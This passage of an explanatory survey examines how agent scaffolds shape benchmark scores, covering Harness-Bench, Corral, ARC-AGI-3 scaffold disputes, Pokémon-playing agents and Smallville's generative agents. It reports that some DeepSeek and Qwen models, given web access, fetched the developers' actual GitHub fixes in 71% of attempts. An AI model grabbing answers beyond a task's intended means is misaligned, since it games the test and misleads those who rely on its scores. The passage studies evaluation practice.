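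The two results are compatible because each team found the most variation in the factor it had varied more widely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, and designed three scaffolds to be very different. Corral's models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while its two scaffolds differed mainly in whether the model wrote its actions as text or as structured requests.

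The same thing happens inside a single experiment. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 general office and programming tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. Leaving out Gemma and Qwen, the two weakest models, the other eight differed by 4.8 to 11.6 points within any one scaffold, so models and scaffolds mattered about equally. With Gemma and Qwen included, the range within a scaffold rises to between 10.9 and 45.6 points, and models seem to matter far more. (Both sets of ranges within a scaffold are calculated from the published scores.)

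Qwen is also the tenth model, whose scores differed most between scaffolds. It scored 65.1 with the OpenCode scaffold and 25.9 with Goose. The researchers traced part of the trouble to Qwen's choice of tools under Goose, and part to runs in which it regained access to a tool but didn't finish the work. Anyone who tested Qwen only with Goose would have badly underestimated it.

Individual cases are harder to interpret because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect documents from participants, one of whom had sent a revised CV and a declaration that was still valid. Luna filed both with Goose, but with a third scaffold, Hermes, it downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. It later checked its files and found no errors because they agreed with one another. The scaffold may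 have caused the mistake, or Luna may have made it by chance.

### What Corral found about reasoning

Corral also bears on planning, because it examined how the agents reached their answers. A language model labeled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and linked the steps that depended on each other. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered some evidence that it didn't use. In 53%, it proposed a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

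Agents ignored evidence most often on workflow tasks such as setting up a molecular simulation, where they did so in 82% of runs. The best agents also came close to full marks on these tasks. Such work follows a known procedure, so an agent can complete it without paying much attention to what it finds. On problems such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, where the evidence ought to determine the next step, even the best combination scored below 60% at the widest scope.

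In another experiment, the researchers copied the opening steps of an earlier successful run into the agent's history and let it continue from there. On workflow tasks, one or two copied steps raised the success rate above normal. On the harder scientific problems, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps. An observer who saw only the final result would have credited the agent with an investigation that was mostly copied from the earlier run.

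Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that poor scientific reasoning comes from the models and that better scaffolds won't fix it. The evidence for this is weaker than for the performance figures. They labelled only runs with the ReAct scaffold, because it makes the model write out its reasoning, so we can't tell whether the percentages would differ with another scaffold. A model may also use a result without writing that it did. The labels seem sound, as they matched human judgements about 96% of the time in a sample of 25 runs. But all three models are now old, and two scaffolds that differ mainly in format are weak evidence for a claim about scaffolds in general.

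### Whether better models need less help

Some evidence suggests that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, in which case the problem may be shrinking. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%.

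Replacing the model can also bring large gains. With one version of SWE-agent, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 49.6% with GPT-5 and 82.2% with GPT-5.5. These gains are good evidence that the scaffolds leave important decisions to the model, unlike ComtradeBench's L0 scaffold, where a better model would not have raised the score.

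The narrowing of the gap between scaffolds is less clear than the gains in score, because scores bunch together near the top of any test and harder tests still show wide gaps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% with one scaffold and 80.2% with another, and across 20 models the median gap between best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. Developers submitted those results using different prompts and budgets, so the scaffold may not explain all of the gap. In *Harness-Bench*, the top model's average score was fairly stable across scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed without any fault varied by 9 points.

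Starace published a prediction that better models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, then tested it using three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test for general assistants. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that on the harder tasks, the most capable model gained the most from a change of scaffold.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a second run

Nearly all of these comparisons lack a basic control, which is to repeat runs with the same model and scaffold and see how much the score varies. Without it, a 5-point difference between scaffolds could be ordinary variation between runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) included this control. They ran seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged.

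On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold reversed the result, from pass to fail or fail to pass, on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same scaffold twice. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its memory.

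Liu and Han found exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, and many of that model's replies had hit a length limit that OpenCode doesn't handle. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, also found that the better scaffold for one model could be worse for another.

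Liu and Han also show that factors other than the scaffold can easily distort such a comparison. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' actual fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. They also cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader could easily have mistaken the first figure for a limit of the scaffold or the model.

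Their result is the strongest evidence against the view that scaffolds usually drive scores, but it doesn't conflict with the ComtradeBench audit. All three of their scaffolds leave the model to find the bug, write the fix and decide when to stop, so swapping one for another is like swapping two versions of L2. The audit changed whether the model or the scaffold made the decisions, and previously identical scores spread across the whole scale.

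Scaffolds in ordinary use can differ in this way on a smaller scale. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models with five scaffolds on 156 cases about banking rules. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds had similar accuracy, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But a small Qwen model got 93.6% of cases correct with a scaffold that added a reviewer, and 82.1% with one that made the model search for the bank's policy itself. For one of the DeepSeek models, the choice of scaffold made no detectable difference.

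## ARC-AGI-3: the same models under different scaffolds

Liu and Han found that three coding scaffolds were often interchangeable. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of wordless puzzle games, the same model could look hopeless under one scaffold and better than most people under another. In March 2026 the games' makers argued that an outside scaffold had made a model look more capable than it was. OpenAI argued in July that the makers' own scaffold was understating the abilities of OpenAI's models.

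### The games and the score

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and the grid changes only in response. According to ARC Prize, the player in ls20 has to carry a symbol across a map, transform it on the way and match it to another object. The official prompt contains none of this and little more than a statement that the model is playing a game and has to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so forgetting a rule does more harm as the game goes on.

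The score compares the agent's moves with a person's:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, and *a* is the number the agent took. If the median is 10 moves and the agent takes 20, the agent scores (10/20)², or 25%. At 50 moves it scores 4%, the minimum for a completed level, because official runs stop at five times the human median. An agent that beats the median can score up to 115% on a level, but this can't make up for levels it never finishes. Because later levels count for more, an agent that completes only the first five levels of a six-level game can score at most 71%.

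Few people would score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 people, who had one attempt at each game they saw. At least two people finished each game, but on the public games the share who finished ranged from 10 out of 10 on r11l to 2 out of 14 on bp35.

Official scores come from one of the two private sets, called *semi-private* because the ARC Prize Foundation has to send its games through AI companies' programming interfaces to test their models. Outside developers mostly report scores on the public games. The two scores aren't comparable, and nobody can convert between them because the foundation's documents disagree about which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public set materially easier, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* calls it harder.

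### March 2026: a scaffold from Duke

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%, all on semi-private games. An agent could get 0.50% by completing only the first level of one six-level game in every ten, at human speed.

The official scaffold was deliberately bare and gave the models no tools. Before the launch, the foundation sponsored a team at Duke University to build a more capable one. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so a record of past grids soon fills the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. The Duke scaffold lets the model write Python code to search the record for what it needs. Its designers worked with three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the others.

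The foundation then ran Opus 4.6 on the full public set. On a variant of a game called tr87, the model scored 0.0% without the Duke scaffold and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models can read the grids and work the controls, since Opus 4.6 did so on tr87 once it had the right strategy. It also concludes that the strategy came from people. Researchers who know what the games are like can build that knowledge into a scaffold, which then works on games that suit it and fails on the rest. If so, part of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the researchers, much as the strategy of *Halo*'s enemies came from the level designers. The foundation therefore kept such scaffolds off its official leaderboard.

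These two games are weak evidence for that reading, though. Neither was among the three the Duke team had worked with, so the 97.1% was also a success on an unfamiliar game. People also found bp35 harder than tr87 (2 of 14 finished it, against 6 of 12). And a tool that lets a model search its own history isn't obviously a strategy for any particular game.

In a later, cleaner test, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Duke team gave models ordinary coding tools and compared their scores with and without a log of every move and grid. The prompt was only about 30 lines long. On the public games, with at most 500 moves per game, the log raised the scores of three models by 15.7 to 21.0 points. Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% with the log.

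GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. When the researchers supplied the log but let the model only read files, it scored 23.1%, so the gain required both the log and the means to process it. In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. Without being asked, GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulator of the game and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. Searching a simulator for a route is planning in the full sense, and the model chose to do it, using the log and programming tools that the scaffold supplied.

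### July 2026: the reasoning that the scaffold threw away

In May the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* presents the traces as a way to see the thinking behind a score. OpenAI's staff then looked at attempts by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and at first formed the same poor impression. The model thought at length about every move and made little progress.

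OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official scaffold. Current models write private reasoning before they reply, and the scaffold discarded it after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 grids, the scaffold also began dropping the oldest part.

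OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old history, replaced it with a summary, a method called *compaction*. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

OpenAI was defending its own model, and it reported only the combined effect of the two changes. But neither change gives the model any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. The official scaffold had hidden some of the model's ability.

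This wasn't obvious from the traces, because people reading them could go back to the model's reasoning from ten moves earlier, and the model couldn't. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning will keep returning to the same questions, and so will a model that can't learn.

News coverage also made an unfair comparison between scores from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3%, which came from the public games, with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists as that model's official score on the semi-private games. Mixing the sets also inflates OpenAI's improvement. Subtracting GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% from 38.3% gives a gain of about 30 points, but the gain on the same games was 25. NVIDIA advertises that its AVO system took Opus 5 from "a 30% model baseline to 100%". This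 figure almost certainly mixes the sets too, because the 30% matches the official semi-private score and outside companies can run only the public games.

### September 2026: 62.7% or 99.9%

By September the foundation was running two scaffolds itself. The *Standard* scaffold is minimal, and the model keeps only what it writes in its visible replies. The *Provider Adapter* uses the memory features each company built for its models, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives semi-private scores for both, at six settings for how much the model reasons before replying.

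| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the scaffolds is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. More reasoning effort helped a lot with the Standard scaffold, probably because the model had to reconstruct so much at each move. It made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, where scores were already close to 100%. The foundation runs each evaluation once, so differences of a point or two in the right-hand column mean little.

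Oddly, with the Standard scaffold the model did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected that even a successful AI would need many more moves than a person. Using few moves is hard to achieve by luck or by trying everything, because every experiment uses a move, and Astra had no walkthroughs of the semi-private games to follow. The result is good evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar rules and act on them efficiently. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

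A reader who had seen only the 17.5% in the table would have formed a very different opinion of the same model.

### Which kind of memory matters

The Provider Adapter differs from the Standard scaffold in several ways. In October, Lencevicius (2026) changed these one at a time for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, in *When the harness decides success*. One of the differences is that the Standard scaffold invites the model to include anything worth remembering in its reply, and the Provider Adapter doesn't.

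| Scaffold | ft09 | sb26 | r11l | cd82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises, keeps reasoning | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

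Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap between the Standard scaffold and the Provider Adapter, without any retained reasoning. Most of what the model needed could evidently be put into a few plain sentences. When Lencevicius removed the invitation to take notes, the mean score fell by 27 points. Retained reasoning then more than made up the loss, so notes and retained reasoning may partly replace each other.

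These figures come from one run per cell, and scores varied widely between runs. Two runs of ft09 with the Standard scaffold scored 58.17 and 18.11. The third row also depends on a replacement run that scored 18.06, after an earlier run ended in an error at 71.43. Lencevicius chose these games because the published gap between scaffolds was large, so the average effect over all the games is probably smaller.

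None of the scaffolds helped the model much on r11l, so memory may not have been the problem in that game. All ten people who tried it finished, but the model's best score was 14.29, which is what a player gets for completing only the first two of six levels at human speed.

Lencevicius also ran a simpler experiment that helps explain why memory matters so much in these games. A small model, GPT-6 Luna, saw a fact early in an episode and needed it later to choose among ten options, but by then the scaffold had dropped the part of the history that contained it. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and succeeded in all 200 episodes, but without that option it succeeded in only 15, about what guessing would give. A model from another company showed the same contrast.

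In many office tasks, an agent that forgets something can reopen the file. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules aren't written down, so an agent that forgets one must use extra moves to rediscover it, which lowers its score. The published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games are consistent with this. With the Standard scaffold, the model cleared 39 of the 47 early levels it reached, but only 15 of 26 from the fourth level onwards. With the Provider Adapter, it cleared 47 of 50 early levels and 63 of 75 from the fourth onwards.

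### A minimal scaffold or the one people use

The foundation defends the minimal scaffold because it gives every model the same interface, so nobody can raise a score by building a cleverer one. The foundation also believes that a future general AI should be able to work under these conditions and decide for itself what is worth writing down.

But the same interface can handicap one model more than another. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that removes it tests them in a condition they weren't trained for. The Decoder also reported a suspicion that the foundation had used an older OpenAI interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. The human testers used for comparison had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so it is hard to see why a model should have to forget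 its own reasoning.

Testing each model as its company deploys it also has a drawback, because the score then includes the effect of the company's memory software, which outsiders can't inspect. A better score may come from better software. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, called this "a potential parity issue" in a reply quoted by The Decoder, but accepted it provided the settings and cost are clearly reported. He ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if any customer could use them.

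The foundation now publishes both results, with labels, which is right because people use them to support different claims. The 99.9% counts against the claim that Astra can't learn unfamiliar games, but only the 62.7% supports the claim that it can manage its own memory through written notes. Neither figure measures the model alone, since the Standard scaffold also reflects a choice about what to forget.

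The boundary may also shift. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the best general ideas from outside scaffolds into their own products, and cites step-by-step reasoning as a precedent. It began as a technique that outsiders added to existing models, and companies later trained models to do it.

### Knowledge of the task and general help

Chollet's rule requires distinguishing help that contains knowledge of the task from help that would be useful on any task. This is easy in extreme cases such as the replay program, which contains the winning moves for one game and would be useless on any other, and compaction, which contains no knowledge of games.

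The Duke scaffold looks closer to the general end, despite what its sponsors wrote in March. Fox and colleagues tested the log on NetHack, a dungeon game with very different rules. An agent played five games in a row and could consult its records of the earlier ones. GPT-5.6's best score in the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without, a gain that insights specific to coloured grids wouldn't have produced.

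Many of the strongest public-set agents go further and tell the model how to approach a game. The prompt for one of them, baseline1, is around 600 lines long and instructs the model to write a simulator in Python, keep correcting it and plan with it. The prompt doesn't contain the rules of any game, but it does say that a program can simulate a game exactly. That is true of every game in ARC-AGI-3, but not of a task like talking to an angry customer. baseline1's success still shows that the model can infer rules, but the idea of building a simulator came from the prompt. With the Duke scaffold, GPT-5.5 built a simulator for m0r0 without being told to.

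The extra instructions seem to have added little. With GPT-5.5 on the public games, baseline1 scored 45.1% in a single playthrough, while the Duke scaffold averaged 41.2%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts only general-purpose submissions, but readers can't tell from the scores whether a submission is general. The scores are self-reported and, for ARC-AGI-3, come from the public games. Tycho, which can delegate building a simulator to a second agent, is listed at 100.0%, Retrodict at 99.9% and baseline1 at 99.0%. NOOA, a general coding agent from NVIDIA, is listed at 85.1%. The foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness" is higher than NOOA, at 95.3%, although its stated purpose is to pack in as much human intelligence as possible. OpenClaw had memory and code execution but scored 5.2%, so general tools don't guarantee a good result. The entries also use different models,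 so the ranking is weak evidence of which scaffold is best.

The foundation's public competition provides a better check, because agents play hidden games that their developers have never seen. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the first milestone prize went to The Duck, a light scaffold in which a small open model writes and runs Python. Its developers found that hand-crafted tools made the model worse. The runner-up included a rule that steers exploratory clicks towards small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. The rule isn't specific to one game and would be a reasonable guess on many screens, but somebody who had looked at ARC-AGI-3 wrote it, so it does contain some knowledge of the games. The third-place developer said that results on the public games were a poor guide to the competition leaderboard.

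Memory can carry task knowledge too. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games with manuals written by GPT-5.6. A system for storing manuals is general help, but a manual for the game being tested is close to an answer key, so Gemini's score mainly shows that it can follow a manual. Whether a memory counts as general help therefore depends on what it contains when the test starts. The Duke scaffold's log started empty for each ARC-AGI-3 game, and everything in it came from the agent's own play.

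Image input is harder to classify. People see the games as images, whereas the official scaffold gives models a grid of text. *VISTA* (2026) replaced the text with images as the first step in building its own scaffold, and reports that this was important to its results, partly because images use less of the context window. The change suits these games particularly well, but it gives the model no information that human players lack, so it arguably removes a handicap when models are compared with people.

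Developers can also put knowledge of a task into the model itself by training it on similar games, and removing the scaffold's help won't reveal that. Opus 5's official score of 30.2% was four times the previous record, and some people wondered whether it had trained on similar games. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern fits training on similar games but can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

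## AI agents playing Pokémon and living in simulated towns

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on private games that nobody can study in advance, whereas the internet is full of guides to *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, two nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player explores a region, catches and trains creatures, and has to win eight badges and a final series of battles. In 2025 these games became a popular public test of AI agents. Most runs were single playthroughs that lasted weeks, so they show an agent's behaviour in great detail but offer little to compare it with.

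### What the 2025 scaffolds supplied

Anthropic began promoting Pokémon as a test in early 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. David Hershey, the Anthropic employee behind the stream Claude Plays Pokémon, says in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that ideally the model would get no preparation or guidance, and that he tries to stay close to that ideal. He still had to help, because Claude was bad at reading the game's blocky graphics. According to Futurism, Claude could also read the player's coordinates from the game's memory.

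Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. His notes, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describe a scaffold that gave the model considerably more. The table draws on both, and on a comparison of the two streams by Bradshaw (2025), *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on *Red* | Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Blue* |
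|---|---|---|
| Game memory read as text | Coordinates and other data | Position, team, map details and the type of each tile |
| Map | A grid over the current screen | A text map of everywhere the agent had explored |
| Route-finding | A tool that walked to any reachable spot on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that planned routes across the explored map |
| Other helpers | A critic, also Claude, that helped to keep its notes in order | A critic, also Gemini, every 25 turns, and a specialist in boulder puzzles |
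| Human changes | Mostly before the stream began | Throughout the first run |
| Progress | Stuck for about 100,000 actions when Gemini had got nearly twice as far | Finished in 813 hours, then in 406.5 hours on a second run |

For part of the first run, Zhang removed the screenshots, and Gemini played about as well using only the text the scaffold provided. Stream viewers who admired how well Gemini understood the screen were crediting it with work the scaffold had done.

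Route-finding is harder to credit to either the model or the scaffold. The route-finding helper was Gemini itself, which Zhang had prompted to simulate a search algorithm by reasoning alone. It found routes of up to 50 moves, and 150 in extreme cases. Working out such a route before taking a step is planning, even though the scaffold had drawn the map. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same scaffold, couldn't find routes that long and progressed much more slowly. So this scaffold left important decisions to the model, unlike the scaffold on ComtradeBench's leaderboard.

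Zhang's part in the first run is easy to underestimate. He wrote in his notes that he gave only one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain enemy twice to get a key. But Bradshaw reports that when Gemini was lost in a maze, Zhang also told it directly to stay on that floor and solve the maze, and Gemini left anyway. Zhang then added the route-finding helper, and Gemini got through. He added the boulder specialist after Gemini had solved two of four puzzles in a cave called Victory Road and had slowed down on the others. According to The Decoder, he also limited its use of items for escaping from dungeons. In each case a person noticed what was holding Gemini back and chose the remedy, so a viewer who credited Gemini with recovering from its failures would have been partly wrong.

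For the second run, Zhang fixed the scaffold in advance and promised not to intervene unless a technical limit trapped the agent. That run showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro with this scaffold could finish *Pokémon Blue* without human help while playing. To find out how much the maps and helpers contributed, Zhang would have had to run the same model without them.

Some episodes are still informative. Gemini once got stuck on a slope because the scaffold pressed buttons too slowly for the player to escape. After trying other things for four hours, it got out by using a move that flies the player to a town. *Gemini 2.5* points out that the trap can't occur in the ordinary game, so the model can't have read the solution in a guide. But it took so long that it is hard to tell whether the model reasoned its way out or ran out of other things to try.

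At one point, Gemini's knowledge of the series misled it, and it spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. The guard wants tea in later remakes of the game, but *Pokémon Blue* has no such item.

### Why nobody could compare the finishing times

OpenAI's models soon appeared to overtake Claude and Gemini. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that GPT-5 finished in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3, and that neither Claude nor Gemini came close.

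But a step can be one button press or a long sequence of them, depending on the scaffold. Counting hours instead favors models that respond quickly, and includes any time an agent spends stuck while its developer builds a new tool. Even Gemini's two runs are hard to compare. The second took half as long, but it used a newer version of the model and had all the helpers from the start. The model was also told to play like a complete newcomer, an instruction Zhang had added to prevent mistakes like the search for tea.

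Repeating the runs would have helped, but few people had the time or money. Bradshaw thought a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year. *Research Notes*, an account of trying Claude, Gemini and o3 on *Pokémon Red*, puts the cost of getting through Mt. Moon, an early cave, at about $1,500 for 50,000 steps.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) covers only the opening of a later game, *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first badge, which made the problem manageable. Five models played with the same scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, so a single run is very weak evidence of how fast it is.

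The same researchers organised a competition on this route, and the winning agent didn't use a language model to choose its moves. Its developers had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. They then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts, and improved the networks by trial and error. The agent reached the first badge in 40 minutes, half the average human time. Bradshaw also mentions a small neural network that learned to beat *Pokémon Red*, helped by rewards that encouraged it to explore particular places until it had done what the game required there. An agent can therefore get through these games without planning as it plays, if its designers have done enough of the planning during training.

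Karten and colleagues found that language models with no training on the route made effectively no progress in *Emerald* without a scaffold. Models using popular coding scaffolds did better but still lost track of where they were in the story.

### Finishing the game from screenshots

Developers gradually took the help away. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), a post by a writer who followed the stream, Gemini finished *Blue* in about March 2026 without the map or the specialist helpers, though it could still write its own route-finding programs. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Red* in May.

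Two earlier Claude models had reached Victory Road but failed at its puzzles, in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. The post attributes Opus 4.7's success mainly to better vision, because it could see the switches. A viewer disagreed in the comments, saying that Opus 4.6 had sometimes noticed the odd-looking tile and even suggested that it might be a switch, but usually dismissed it as decoration, which is a mistake of reasoning rather than vision. The scaffold had also changed. Opus 4.7 could zoom in, save screenshots and press more buttons per turn, but it no longer had a critic. Running Opus 4.6 with the new scaffold would help separate these explanations.

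Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in June 2026, reports that Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from raw screenshots. The model had no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory, which makes the result easier to interpret. Earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with additional tools. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten *FireRed* with a vision-only scaffold.

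This removes the main doubt about the 2025 runs. Fable 5 did better than its predecessors with less help, so the scaffold can't explain the improvement. The result also shows that a language model doesn't need a program to read the screen or navigate for it. However, Anthropic doesn't define its "minimal" scaffold or give the number of steps or attempts. A full record of such a long game would be more than a model can read at once, so the scaffold presumably kept notes or summaries.

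In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze tested the first part of the claim with a scaffold of about 800 lines of code. At each turn, Fable 5 saw one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns it summarised what had happened, and the summary replaced the older history. It played a Chinese translation of the game and won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

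Fable 5 followed its plan competently, but it had recalled the plan instead of working it out from the game. At turn 78 of the log, it wrote in its notes that it should go to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from a shop and take it back to the professor. It didn't receive the parcel until 141 turns later. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon, but this made little difference.

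In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze followed up by giving the same model and scaffold a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, which the model was unlikely to have read about. Both runs lasted 2,000 turns.

| | *FireRed* | Unfamiliar game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | 2.5 to 3 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Times the model wrote that it was "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations noted | 6 | 34 |
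| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

In the unfamiliar game, Fable 5 lost to another recruit, wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. But it walked past a Pokémon Center, a building that heals the player's team, and when a quest later required it to go there, it couldn't work out where the building was. It could apparently plan a fight but not keep a map of the town in its notes.

The difference in progress is suggestive, but qingze acknowledges that the new game also has harder mazes, and there was only one run of each. A third game, *Pokémon Crystal*, complicates the comparison. It is an official game with plenty of guides, but Fable 5 never got past an early road, despite 763 turns and several restarts. qingze suspects that the model remembers this game's map in less detail. The model may also just have had trouble with the layout of that road.

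Pokémon is also forgiving. A player who loses a battle goes back to a Pokémon Center with half their money and can try again as often as they like. Finishing the game therefore shows that an agent is persistent and can eventually make progress, but it doesn't require a good plan at any particular moment. Someone could run Fable 5 several times on *FireRed* with the roads and towns rearranged to separate memory from navigation. qingze has said this will be the next experiment.

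### A party in a simulated town

An agent playing Pokémon gets its goal from the game. Researchers can also write goals into the characters in a simulated town, and a reader may mistake those goals for the characters' own ideas.

The best-known example is *Generative Agents*, by Park and colleagues (2023). They built Smallville, a small town that resembles *The Sims*, and used a language model to decide what its 25 residents did and said. Each resident started with a short written biography. One of them, Isabella Rodriguez, ran a café, and the researchers made her want to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. They also gave another resident, Maria, a crush on a man called Klaus.

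The agents then organised the party themselves. Isabella invited people she met and asked Maria to help decorate, and Maria invited Klaus. Over two simulated days, the number of residents who knew about the party rose from one to 13. Of the 12 Isabella had invited, five came, three said they were busy, and four had sounded interested but never made plans to attend. The patchy turnout is some evidence that nobody had scripted the guests' behaviour. The record supports the claim that the agents could spread an invitation and act on it, but not the claim that they came up with the idea of a party.

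The scaffold also shaped how the agents acted. It had the model write a plan for each day and then break the plan into smaller pieces. It stored what each agent experienced, and chose which memories to show the model by a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score fell the longer the agent went without using it, the model itself rated the memory's importance, and relevance measured how closely the memory matched the current situation. The scaffold also periodically prompted the model to draw broader conclusions from recent memories, a step Park and colleagues called *reflection*.

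To test these parts, the researchers interviewed the agents after the two days and removed the parts in turn. One hundred people ranked how believable the answers were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings.

| Version | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Answers written by crowdworkers | 22.95 |
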